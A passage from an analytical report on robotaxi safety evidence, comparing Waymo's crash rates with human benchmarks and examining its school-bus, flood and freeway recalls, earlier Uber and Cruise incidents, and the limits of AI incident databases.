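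Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in 49.96 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (rate ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

This result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes were reportable. Waymo had 372 driverless crashes among the 736. Its rate would be 7.4 per million, well above the human rate, if all of them counted, and 0.5 if only the 25 clear cases did. For Waymo's rate to equal the human one, about 203 crashes would have to be reportable, which would mean the researchers wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 they excluded. That seems unlikely, given how minor many of the incidents were.

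Teoh and colleagues checked their ratings against signs of police involvement in the federal data. They found such signs in 68% of the reportable crashes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the other 577, which is about 92 crashes. The police were involved in about 180 crashes altogether, more than the 159 that the researchers counted, although the researchers concluded that their count is, if anything, too high. Passers-by may be quicker to call the police about a car with no driver. Raising Waymo's count by the ratio of 180 to 159 would still leave its rate 64% below the human one.

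### Results by city and type of crash

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.56 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin figure is almost useless for comparison because two crashes in 555,000 miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. San Francisco has more data, but the upper end of its 95% interval, 2.3 crashes per million miles, is only just below the human rate.

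The crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco may be too low for a fair comparison. It covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo drove mostly in the city, where traffic is denser. Police in the San Francisco area also seem to record few minor crashes, since 53% of the recorded human crashes caused an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate.

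The mix of cities has little effect on the overall result, even though Waymo did over half its driving in Phoenix. Applying each city's human crash rate to the miles Waymo drove there gives 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran into the back of another vehicle | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
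| Hit from behind by another vehicle | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Hit a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Any known injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

Waymo's cars rarely ran into the vehicle ahead or crashed on their own. The evidence that other drivers hit them from behind less often is weaker, because the interval for that ratio includes 1, which would mean no difference. Crashes with pedestrians and cyclists were too few to support a conclusion either way. The estimated cyclist crash rate was 1.19 times the human rate, but the true rate could be anywhere from just over a third of the human rate to nearly four times it.

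Waymo had no fatal crashes in these miles. At the human rate, it would have had about 1.1 on average, and a one in three chance of having none.

### Waymo's own comparisons

Waymo has published similar comparisons as its fleet has grown. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) covers 7.1 million miles to October 2023 and reports 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extends the work to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

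Waymo now updates its figures every quarter. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 220 million miles to March 2026. The September release, which covers 271.3 million miles to the end of June, reported a 95% reduction in these crashes, 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag opened.

These injury results look almost identical to IIHS's, but the methods are quite different. Waymo's *Safety Impact* web page, which contains the data, explains the company's method.

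| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, to December 2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Robotaxi crashes that count as injury crashes | Those with a known injury that a person would probably or possibly have reported | Any with an alleged injury |
| Human drivers | All vehicles in the whole urban area | Passenger vehicles in the same counties, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives |
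| Unreported human crashes | No correction, but minor robotaxi crashes removed | Injury rate raised on the assumption that 32% go unreported |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Reduction | 81% | 82% |

Waymo counts more than twice as many of its own injury crashes per mile as IIHS does, but it also compares them with a human rate two and a half times as high as the one IIHS uses, so the two methods give similar reductions. Even the combination least favorable to Waymo, its own higher crash count and the lower human rate from IIHS, gives a 55% reduction. The choice of method therefore affects how large the reduction is, but not whether there is one.

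The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap between the human rates. If 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, the true rate is the recorded rate divided by 0.68, or 47% higher. Without that correction, the human rate Waymo uses would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction in the airbag comparison, which shows the same 82% reduction. Some human drivers' airbag crashes probably go unreported too, which would make the true reduction larger.

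Most of the remaining gap probably comes from location. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* notes that downtown San Francisco has far more crashes per mile than the suburbs of Phoenix. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) reports that Waymo's San Francisco service moved into busier areas after its commercial launch. Human drivers where it then drove crashed over 30% more often than the county average. Waymo therefore divides each city into small map cells and gives more weight to those where its cars drive most.

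This adjustment is reasonable, but it matters a lot in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that IIHS found for the wider area. Waymo publishes the data by cell, so an outside team could work out how much of that difference comes from the adjustment.

The larger record helps with questions that 50 million miles couldn't settle. Waymo's cars were in 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the human rate, so the cyclist result in the IIHS study was probably chance. They were in 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The largest reduction was in intersection crashes, with 15 compared with 404 expected. Rear-end collisions were only 48% below the expected number, at 88 compared with 169, and make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

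The 95% reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries is based on only about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected. Waymo uses police reports to decide which injuries were serious, and if it can't get a report in time, it lists the severity as "unknown". If three of the unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90%. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths because it doesn't yet have enough miles for one, which is consistent with the RAND calculation described earlier.

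Waymo announced in September that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. This is an estimate, not a minimum. It is the number of injury crashes expected from the human benchmark minus the number Waymo actually had, assuming one injured person per crash. If the benchmark were half as high, Waymo would still have 64% fewer injury crashes than expected, but the number avoided would fall to about 330.

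A running total can also hide a recent change. Waymo combines all driverless miles since the service began, across all software versions. If its injury crash rate had doubled between April and June 2026, when it drove about 50 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. Separate figures for each quarter would reveal such a change sooner, though with wider intervals. Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, recommend choosing the reporting period before looking at the results, so that nobody can pick a flattering one.

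### Objections to the comparisons

Critics often object that robotaxis avoid difficult roads, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Both the IIHS study and Waymo's figures exclude freeways for human drivers as well as for Waymo's cars, so the exclusion doesn't bias the comparison. But neither comparison can show whether Waymo's cars would have avoided the freeway crashes, which made up 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS study areas. The fleet's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 is a reason not to assume that they would.

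Waymo's cars and human drivers may also use different kinds of roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. None were on roads with limits above 45 mph, where at least a fifth of human crashes happened. Teoh and colleagues couldn't adjust for this because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit. Waymo's weighting by location should remove some of the difference, but it still compares the cars with people driving in the same areas, not on the "identical routes" Quartz described.

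Robotaxis often travel with nobody inside to be hurt, but this explains only a small part of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 31 involved an empty car. About 19% of those caused a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of the 33 crashes in which the car had passengers. If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the others, the number of injury crashes would rise from 21 to 29, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 75% to 66%. Waymo's airbags also open whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in crashes that open an airbag is just as large.

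Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on the question. A city that wants fewer people hurt can count an empty seat as a benefit. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi needs the risk for occupied cars, but Waymo doesn't publish separate mileage for driving with and without passengers. Empty trips also add traffic. On Waymo's figures, a robotaxi could drive 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a walk or a bus ride may not replace any human-driven miles.

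Teoh and colleagues regard the average driver and the careful driver as equally legitimate comparators. Comparison with the average driver shows how crashes would change if robotaxis replaced existing traffic. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many would say a machine should do better. Comparison with careful drivers shows whether the machine drives as well as a person can, but it requires the mileage of sober, attentive drivers, which no database records.

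Researchers have tried several substitutes. Goodall combined crash rates with studies of filmed driving to estimate the crash rate of a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. In simulations, Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the hazard. The insurance study compared Waymo's cars with recent models, which have features such as automatic braking. Waymo's property-damage claims were 86% lower than those of the newer cars and its injury claims 90% lower, close to the results against all cars. However, newer cars don't necessarily have careful drivers. A 2024 study by Chen and Shladover, cited in Jang's pricing paper, compared the crash rates of Waymo and Cruise with those of Uber drivers in San Francisco, but Waymo argues that no public data allow such a comparison across many cities and types of crash.

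A group of drivers would have to crash less than a third as often as average to match Waymo's rate in the IIHS figures. Some careful drivers may manage that, though they couldn't avoid every crash, because other people would still run into them. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 crashes.

Waymo also supplies much of the evidence on itself. IIHS chose the human comparator and rated the crashes, but it used Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions. Only a very large mileage error could reverse the result, because with 64 crashes the cars would match the human rate only if they had driven 15.8 million miles instead of 50 million. Omitted crashes would be harder to detect. Companies must report crashes by law, and NHTSA can investigate, but the agency took action against Cruise in 2024 for failing to report a pedestrian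 crash fully. Auditing the mileage and a sample of the vehicle logs would answer this objection better than further analysis of the same data.

Finally, crash counts can miss the effects of a robotaxi that blocks an intersection without hitting anything. Waymo says it counts a crash if another vehicle runs into a stopped robotaxi, but not if a driver swerves around the robotaxi and hits someone else. It excludes the second kind to match police data, which also omit vehicles that weren't hit. The rule is fair if robotaxis and people cause such crashes equally often, but it would favor a fleet that stops in the road more often than people do. Crash counts also omit delays to traffic and ambulances, and illegal passes of school buses that end without a collision. A fleet can therefore have a low crash rate despite a paralysis like the one in San Francisco in December 2025, so a city would have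 to record the number and length of blockages separately.

### Companies that don't publish mileage

IIHS researchers didn't have mileage for Cruise's driverless cars, so they could describe the cars' crashes but couldn't say whether the cars were safer than human drivers. They counted 41 reportable crashes, 32 of them in San Francisco. If those 32 took place over 5 million miles, the rate was 6.4 per million miles, far above the human rate of 2.40. If they took place over 20 million miles, the rate was 1.6, close to Waymo's.

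Tesla's robotaxis can't be assessed in this way either. In July 2026, IIHS said that Waymo was the only company to volunteer its driverless mileage. For years Tesla has published miles per crash for customers' cars using its driver-assistance software, but those cars have a person at the wheel, so the figures can't show how often a driverless Tesla crashes.

A robotaxi company's mileage data needs to be broken down by city, month and road type to be useful, with separate totals for trips with and without a human supervisor. Scanlon and colleagues urge other companies to release such data. Waymo has an obvious interest in this because its own figures are good, but IIHS wants the federal government to require much the same. IIHS also wants one record per crash, standard descriptions of damage and a ban on blacking out whole narratives. Without such changes, researchers will have to keep reading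 every report by hand, which Teoh and colleagues consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

### Comparing crash types without mileage

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types in automated vehicles with the mix among human drivers. This doesn't require mileage data, so the comparison can include every company that files federal reports. It can't show who crashes more often, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix as human drivers.

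Jang reduced 3,773 federal filings from 2021 to 2026 to 2,450 incidents, of which 828 fell within 2021–2024, the years with available national data on human crashes. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to assign a crash type based on each description. Jang then tried several definitions of a crash serious enough to compare with police records. Some were based on injuries, towing and airbags, and others on the reasonable-person test. Jang counted a difference only if it appeared under every definition.

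The share of crashes involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across the path of another, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. The single-vehicle result is more secure. When Jang checked the model's labels against other fields in the reports, the model had found every single-vehicle crash but had wrongly labeled some other crashes as single-vehicle, so correcting its errors makes the difference larger. The reports have no field that could confirm the turning crashes, and a rough check that didn't use the model supported that result in only some comparisons.

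Earlier work also seems to show the opposite for turning. Jang, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) found that automated vehicles were about twice as likely as human-driven ones to have an accident while turning, and about five times as likely at dawn or dusk. Their data included cars with driver assistance as well as driverless ones, and they compared the odds of an accident under matched conditions, not the mix of crashes. Jang et al. therefore do not try to reconcile the two results.

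Jang also compared how often cars strike and are struck in rear-end crashes. Among human drivers, there is one striking vehicle for each one struck, so the ratio is 1. For driverless cars, it was 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.23. The ratio can substitute for a crash rate if the number of times a car is struck rises in proportion to how much it drives. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that any type of crash can provide such a baseline for a driverless car, because the software changes every part of the driving. If a robotaxi brakes abruptly and more drivers hit it from behind, the ratio falls even though the robotaxi hits others just as often.

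The IIHS data include mileage, so they allow a check on this for Waymo. Waymo's cars struck another vehicle from behind twice and were struck 13 times, a ratio of 0.15, close to Jang's. They were also struck 40% less often per mile than human drivers, so there is no sign that abrupt braking produced the low ratio. Jang's method would be most valuable for companies that don't publish mileage, but it has little data on them. Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes, and without Waymo the interval for the ratio runs from 0 to 0.45.

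The study also found problems in the federal data that could mislead other researchers. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered "remote", so a search for "none" finds 455 Waymo crashes and only one other. Towing is a poor sign of severity because companies collect cars that can't restart themselves, even if they are barely damaged. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159. If every tow were treated as a sign of a serious crash, reversing would account for ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes were left.

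Using a language model could avoid the need to read every report by hand, but it has weaknesses. Jang found that in about 18% of tests, irrelevant changes to a description, such as a different company name, altered the model's rating of whether people would report the crash. The model's answers also tended to follow the company's account of events. The recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. Jang therefore calculated the rear-end ratio from the recorded contact points. The IIHS researchers used the same kind of company-written descriptions to decide which vehicle struck the other, so they may also have missed some crashes in which the automated car was the striking vehicle.

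## Investigations of single incidents

A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't raise its fleet's crash rate. US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be about to cross the road. Starting in September 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this rule. An investigation of such events can show how a failure happened and what would have to change, but not how often it happens.

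### How the school-bus violations began

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In September 2025 the company deployed a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to get out of the way, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that Waymo submitted to NHTSA. The feature hadn't caused this behaviour before the release, so testing either the feature or the new prediction software alone could easily have missed the fault.

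On September 22 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo found this through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known case. On the same day in Atlanta, another Waymo car stopped for a bus, then drove around its front and along its left side, passing near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry on October 17 because of media coverage of the Atlanta case (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency had only this one report, but it thought there had very likely been other incidents because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

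The school district in Austin, Texas, had much more evidence. Its buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing an extended stop arm, and by late November it had documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one in which the car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations. Education Week (2026) reports that the Los Angeles district had no documented incidents, which could mean that there were none or that nobody recorded them.

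Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in these events. Between November 5 and 17, the company installed an update on all affected cars so that staying still for a school bus took priority over clearing its path. It also told the Austin district in a letter on November 5 that updates were in place. The district counted five more violations after that letter, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine. Some of the cars involved may not have received the update yet, which would weaken the violations as evidence against it.

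In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo on November 24 whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on December 10. All of them already had the update, so the recall did not change how they drove, but it put the fault and the remedy on the public record. Shepardson (2025), in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, reports that Waymo believed the update had "meaningfully improved performance".

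### The remote assistant's wrong answer

The violations continued in 2026. The best-documented one took place in Austin just before 8 a.m. on January 12. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate companies, reconstructed it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed in the lane next to the Waymo car, an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

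The NTSB calls its account preliminary and has not yet determined a probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is misleading. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. The agent clearly gave the wrong answer, but investigators also have to explain why. The image may have been poor, or the agent may have had too little time. The bus had strobing lights, and a picture taken between flashes could show them dark. Waymo has been testing with the district's buses to learn more about stop-arm lighting patterns.

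Like the crash statistics, Waymo's records might have missed this failure. They would have shown that the car stopped, sent a query about whether the signals were active, received the answer that they weren't, and drove on, which looks like correct behaviour. The evidence of the failure came from the school district's cameras on the bus.

The Austin event also showed a weakness in the human backup. The car had already stopped and the situation was safe until the remote agent's wrong answer made it dangerous. Measuring response times would not have exposed this problem, unlike the one in the San Francisco blackout, when cars waited too long for answers from remote staff.

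A wrong "no" is much more dangerous than a wrong "yes", because it can send a car towards a child, while a wrong "yes" holds up traffic for a minute or so. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm a "no", or keep the car still until the bus moves. A second agent would help less than expected, because two people looking at the same bad image will often make the same mistake.

An evaluator could measure how accurate remote staff are by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their normal queue. By the zero-event rule, 300 scenes without an error would rule out an error rate above 1%. The scenes should include bright sun, partly hidden stop arms and passing cars, since easy scenes would make the staff look more reliable than they are.

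### Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers around buses

Waymo replies that its cars outperform human drivers around school buses. This is plausible, because human drivers often break the same rule. In the January event, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin district recorded thousands of stop-arm violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Waymo's Safety Board looked at human violation rates before it decided on the recall, but the report Waymo filed with NHTSA doesn't include them.

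Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires each group's rate of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Suppose the cameras recorded 5,000 violations by human drivers and 20 by Waymo's cars. Waymo's cars would have the lower rate only if they accounted for more than about one in 250 encounters. The count should cover only buses in the area where Waymo operates, which was 140 square miles of Austin in January, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). It should also include vehicles that stopped properly, which cameras designed to catch violators may not record.

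Waymo can't supply a reliable rate from its own logs alone. If the car or the remote agent wrongly decides that a bus has no active signals, the log may not count the event as an encounter. A better method would match each bus's record of when and where its stop arm was out with the positions of Waymo's cars. The district has the bus data, and Waymo has the car data.

The study should also record how dangerous each violation was. Waymo's report notes that the cars could still detect pedestrians with their sensors while passing a bus. A car that passes slowly while tracking every child is probably less dangerous than a distracted driver passing at 35 mph, although both break the law. Speed and distance to the nearest child would show whether Waymo's violations are less dangerous.

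### Whether the school-bus update worked

NHTSA's November 2026 recall query, an investigation of the update, covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency found that most of the incidents it identified came after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is hidden from the public and that the query isn't a finding against Waymo.

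The finding shows that the update didn't end the violations, not that it had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete. If NHTSA's count runs to November 2026, it includes about nine months of school after the update. If the number of cars and the violation rate had stayed the same, there would have been about 4.5 times as many violations after the update as before it. Even if the update had halved the rate, more than two thirds of the violations would have come afterwards.

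The causes of the later incidents matter as well as their number. The update was meant to stop cars from driving on to clear a bus's path, but in the January event the car drove on because a person told it that the bus had no active signals. An update can completely fix one fault while the same kind of violation continues for another reason. NHTSA is therefore right to investigate what caused the later incidents as well as whether the remedy was adequate. If most of those incidents involved remote staff, Waymo would need to change its procedures and training more than its driving software.

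Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation depends on someone recording the violation and reporting it to the police. For example, the first known event in September 2025 didn't lead to a citation.

A company can calculate how long to wait before declaring such a fix successful. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations over about seven weeks. At that rate it would expect three in 13 days, so by the zero-event rule, two weeks without a citation would have been good evidence that the rate had fallen. Showing a 90% fall would take about 18 school weeks without a citation, assuming the same number of cars and equally thorough reporting. Waymo described its update as an improvement less than three weeks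 after completing it.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. The flood swept it into a creek. The failure was in the driving decision that followed detection, so the car would have passed a test of water detection alone.

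Waymo restricted its operations the same day. It changed its weather rules and maps to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The response was much faster than in the school-bus case, where eight weeks passed between the first known event and the completed update. A limit on operations needs no new software, so a company can impose one before it understands the cause. The Austin district had asked for such a limit, to keep Waymo's cars off the road at school times.

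The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the fault may have existed for up to four years, while the fleet drove most of its first 220 million driverless miles. Those miles provided little evidence about floods because the cars rarely met one on a fast road. The report doesn't state a cause. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* blames the lack of a rule requiring cars to stop for water, but gives no evidence from inside the company.

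In May, NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report because the company had not yet supplied a permanent remedy (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). Nine days later, on May 20, another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta. Waymo then paused service there and in three Texas cities, having already suspended it in San Antonio in late April, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

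The interim measure restricted where and when Waymo's cars drove. It didn't change how they responded to water, so its failure in Atlanta doesn't support The Next Web's conclusion that the "software patch didn't work". The measure failed because the flood came before any official weather alert and before Waymo's other triggers took effect, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. The recall also concerned only higher-speed roads, so if the Atlanta street was a slow one, the restrictions might not have applied even with a warning.

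Floods disrupted robotaxis again on November 18, this time in San Francisco. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets. The Machine Record, an online registry of AI incidents, reports in *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. Waymo paused service at around 11 a.m. One car blocked a flooded intersection, and another broke down or got stuck elsewhere in the city.

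These events are hard to interpret without the cars' logs, because a car can block a flooded street either by driving into deep water or by correctly stopping in front of it. Driving in would suggest that the fault remains, while stopping would suggest that Waymo had fixed it but created a traffic problem. An investigator would need the car's speed, the depth of the water and the time when its software commanded the stop.

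Restrictions also make a permanent fix harder to test. If Waymo keeps its cars away from floods, they will have fewer flood incidents whether or not the software has improved. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Bloomberg that the company would probably need a lot of driving in such conditions, perhaps with people at the wheel. Staged tests in shallow and deep water could provide some of the evidence without risk to the public.

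### Repeated remedies

Waymo's problem with closed freeway lanes followed a similar course. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026, before the June recall. According to NHTSA, it was still developing software to recognise and avoid construction zones at the time of the recall. By November its cars were back on some freeways, and three of them drove into a closure on Highway 101. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the company then issued another recall over closed lanes, along with one over manual traffic control. The table lists the evidence that would show whether each remedy works.

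| Problem | First remedy | Later events | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | Software update, November 2025 | Violations until at least March 2026 | Violations per stopped bus, sorted by cause |
| Flooded roads | Limits on place and weather, April 2026 | Atlanta in May, San Francisco in November | Whether cars stop before deep water in staged tests |
| Closed freeway lanes | Limits on freeway driving, May 2026 | Three cars in one closure, November 2026 | Share of closures that cars avoid, with a safety driver ready |

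A company should choose these measures, and the result that would count as failure, before it releases a fix. Otherwise it can always explain a later event as a different problem. Sometimes that explanation will be true, as it may be for the January bus event, but outsiders need a way to check it.

### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Earlier crashes had already shown that an investigation must cover more than the driving software. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* describes one on March 18, 2018, in which an Uber test car with a safety driver hit and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and didn't predict her path. The NTSB nevertheless gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she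 was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers. Better object recognition might have prevented the crash, but Uber's backup would still have depended on a bored safety driver staying alert for hours.

When a company controls the evidence from a crash, its reports can omit important facts. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. A crash count would have included one injury crash whether or not the reports mentioned it, but the dragging was the most important fact for judging whether the cars were safe. Investigators therefore need the full video and vehicle log from the start, along with any available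 evidence from people outside the company.

### What incident databases can show about trends

Incident databases collect many such cases, mostly from news reports. They are useful for finding out what can go wrong. The number of entries per year is not a reliable measure of whether AI is becoming more or less dangerous, because it also rises when companies deploy more systems or when journalists take more interest.

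*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such counts track actual incidents. It compared 75 automated-vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile from media reports, with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such vehicles. From 2019 to early 2025, the correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12. Allowing for reporting delays raised it to 0.20 at most, which was still not statistically significant.

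They also sorted each month into one of six phases, modelled on the way health agencies describe an epidemic:

| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has reported an incident |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use of the system |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate is high and stable |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue at a lower rate and with less harm |
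| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild |

The database and the mandatory reports gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Abraham and colleagues give the period of overlap as 85 months, but the dates they state cover only 74, so the exact figures may need correction. Some mismatch is unsurprising because the two sources count different things. A scraped bumper, for example, belongs in a California report but rarely makes the news. Even so, the mismatch means that the number of media reports is not a sound basis for inferring a trend in crash risk.

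Incidents were reported an average of 170 days after they happened, so the most recent months on a chart will tend to look safer than they were. Abraham and colleagues try to correct for such delays, as health agencies do when test results arrive late. They also divide incidents by miles driven where they can. The number of incidents stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024 while the rate per mile appeared to fall, but the fall could have been due to chance (p = 0.27).

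Because the statistics alone performed poorly, Abraham and colleagues propose that a panel of experts use the database and their knowledge of deployments to decide the phase. As a demonstration, they read the incident reports and identified Waymo's arrival in California, Cruise's expansion and Cruise's exit as the main changes in risk. The proposal is reasonable because an expert would know that a jump in incidents followed a jump in the number of cars. But they had already analysed the California data, so the exercise doesn't show that an independent panel would reach the same answer. A fairer test would give several panels only the media reports and compare their conclusions with each other and with the mandatory records.

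The demonstration also assumes that developers rarely make their cars less safe, so changes in the number of incidents mostly follow changes in mileage. The school-bus case is a counterexample, because Waymo's September 2025 release made its cars worse around buses while the company was trying to improve them. A panel that relied on this assumption could have attributed the new violations to a larger fleet and missed the software fault.

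The phases could still help describe such a case. School-bus violations by Waymo's cars seem to have moved from "no evidenced occurrence" to "rapid expansion" within about two months. Whether they are now "rare and mitigated" depends on the number of violations per stopped bus, which no database can supply.

News-based records can miss even well-publicised events. The Next Web described the flood recall as Waymo's third since February 2024, leaving out the school-bus recall five months earlier. An analyst who relied on that article would undercount Waymo's recalls, even though NHTSA publishes every recall report.

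## How evidence becomes permission, limits or withdrawal

A physical AI system usually reaches the public through a series of decisions. Regulators or developers decide whether to allow a supervised trial, remove the human supervisor, let the system into new places or tasks, and release software updates. If the system proves dangerous, they have to restrict it or take it out of service. Each decision needs its own evidence, and it is easy to accept weaker evidence than the decision requires.

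| Decision | Evidence it needs | Weaker evidence that people may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Start a supervised trial | Staged tests of the hazards at the site, and of whether the supervisor can take over in time | High scores on stored images |
| Remove the supervisor | Supervised operation in the same domain, with a review of what would have happened without each takeover | Supervised hours without an injury |
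| Expand to new places or tasks | Results under the conditions that differ | A good average from the old sites |
| Update the software | Past failures replayed on the new version, then a limited release | The old version's record |
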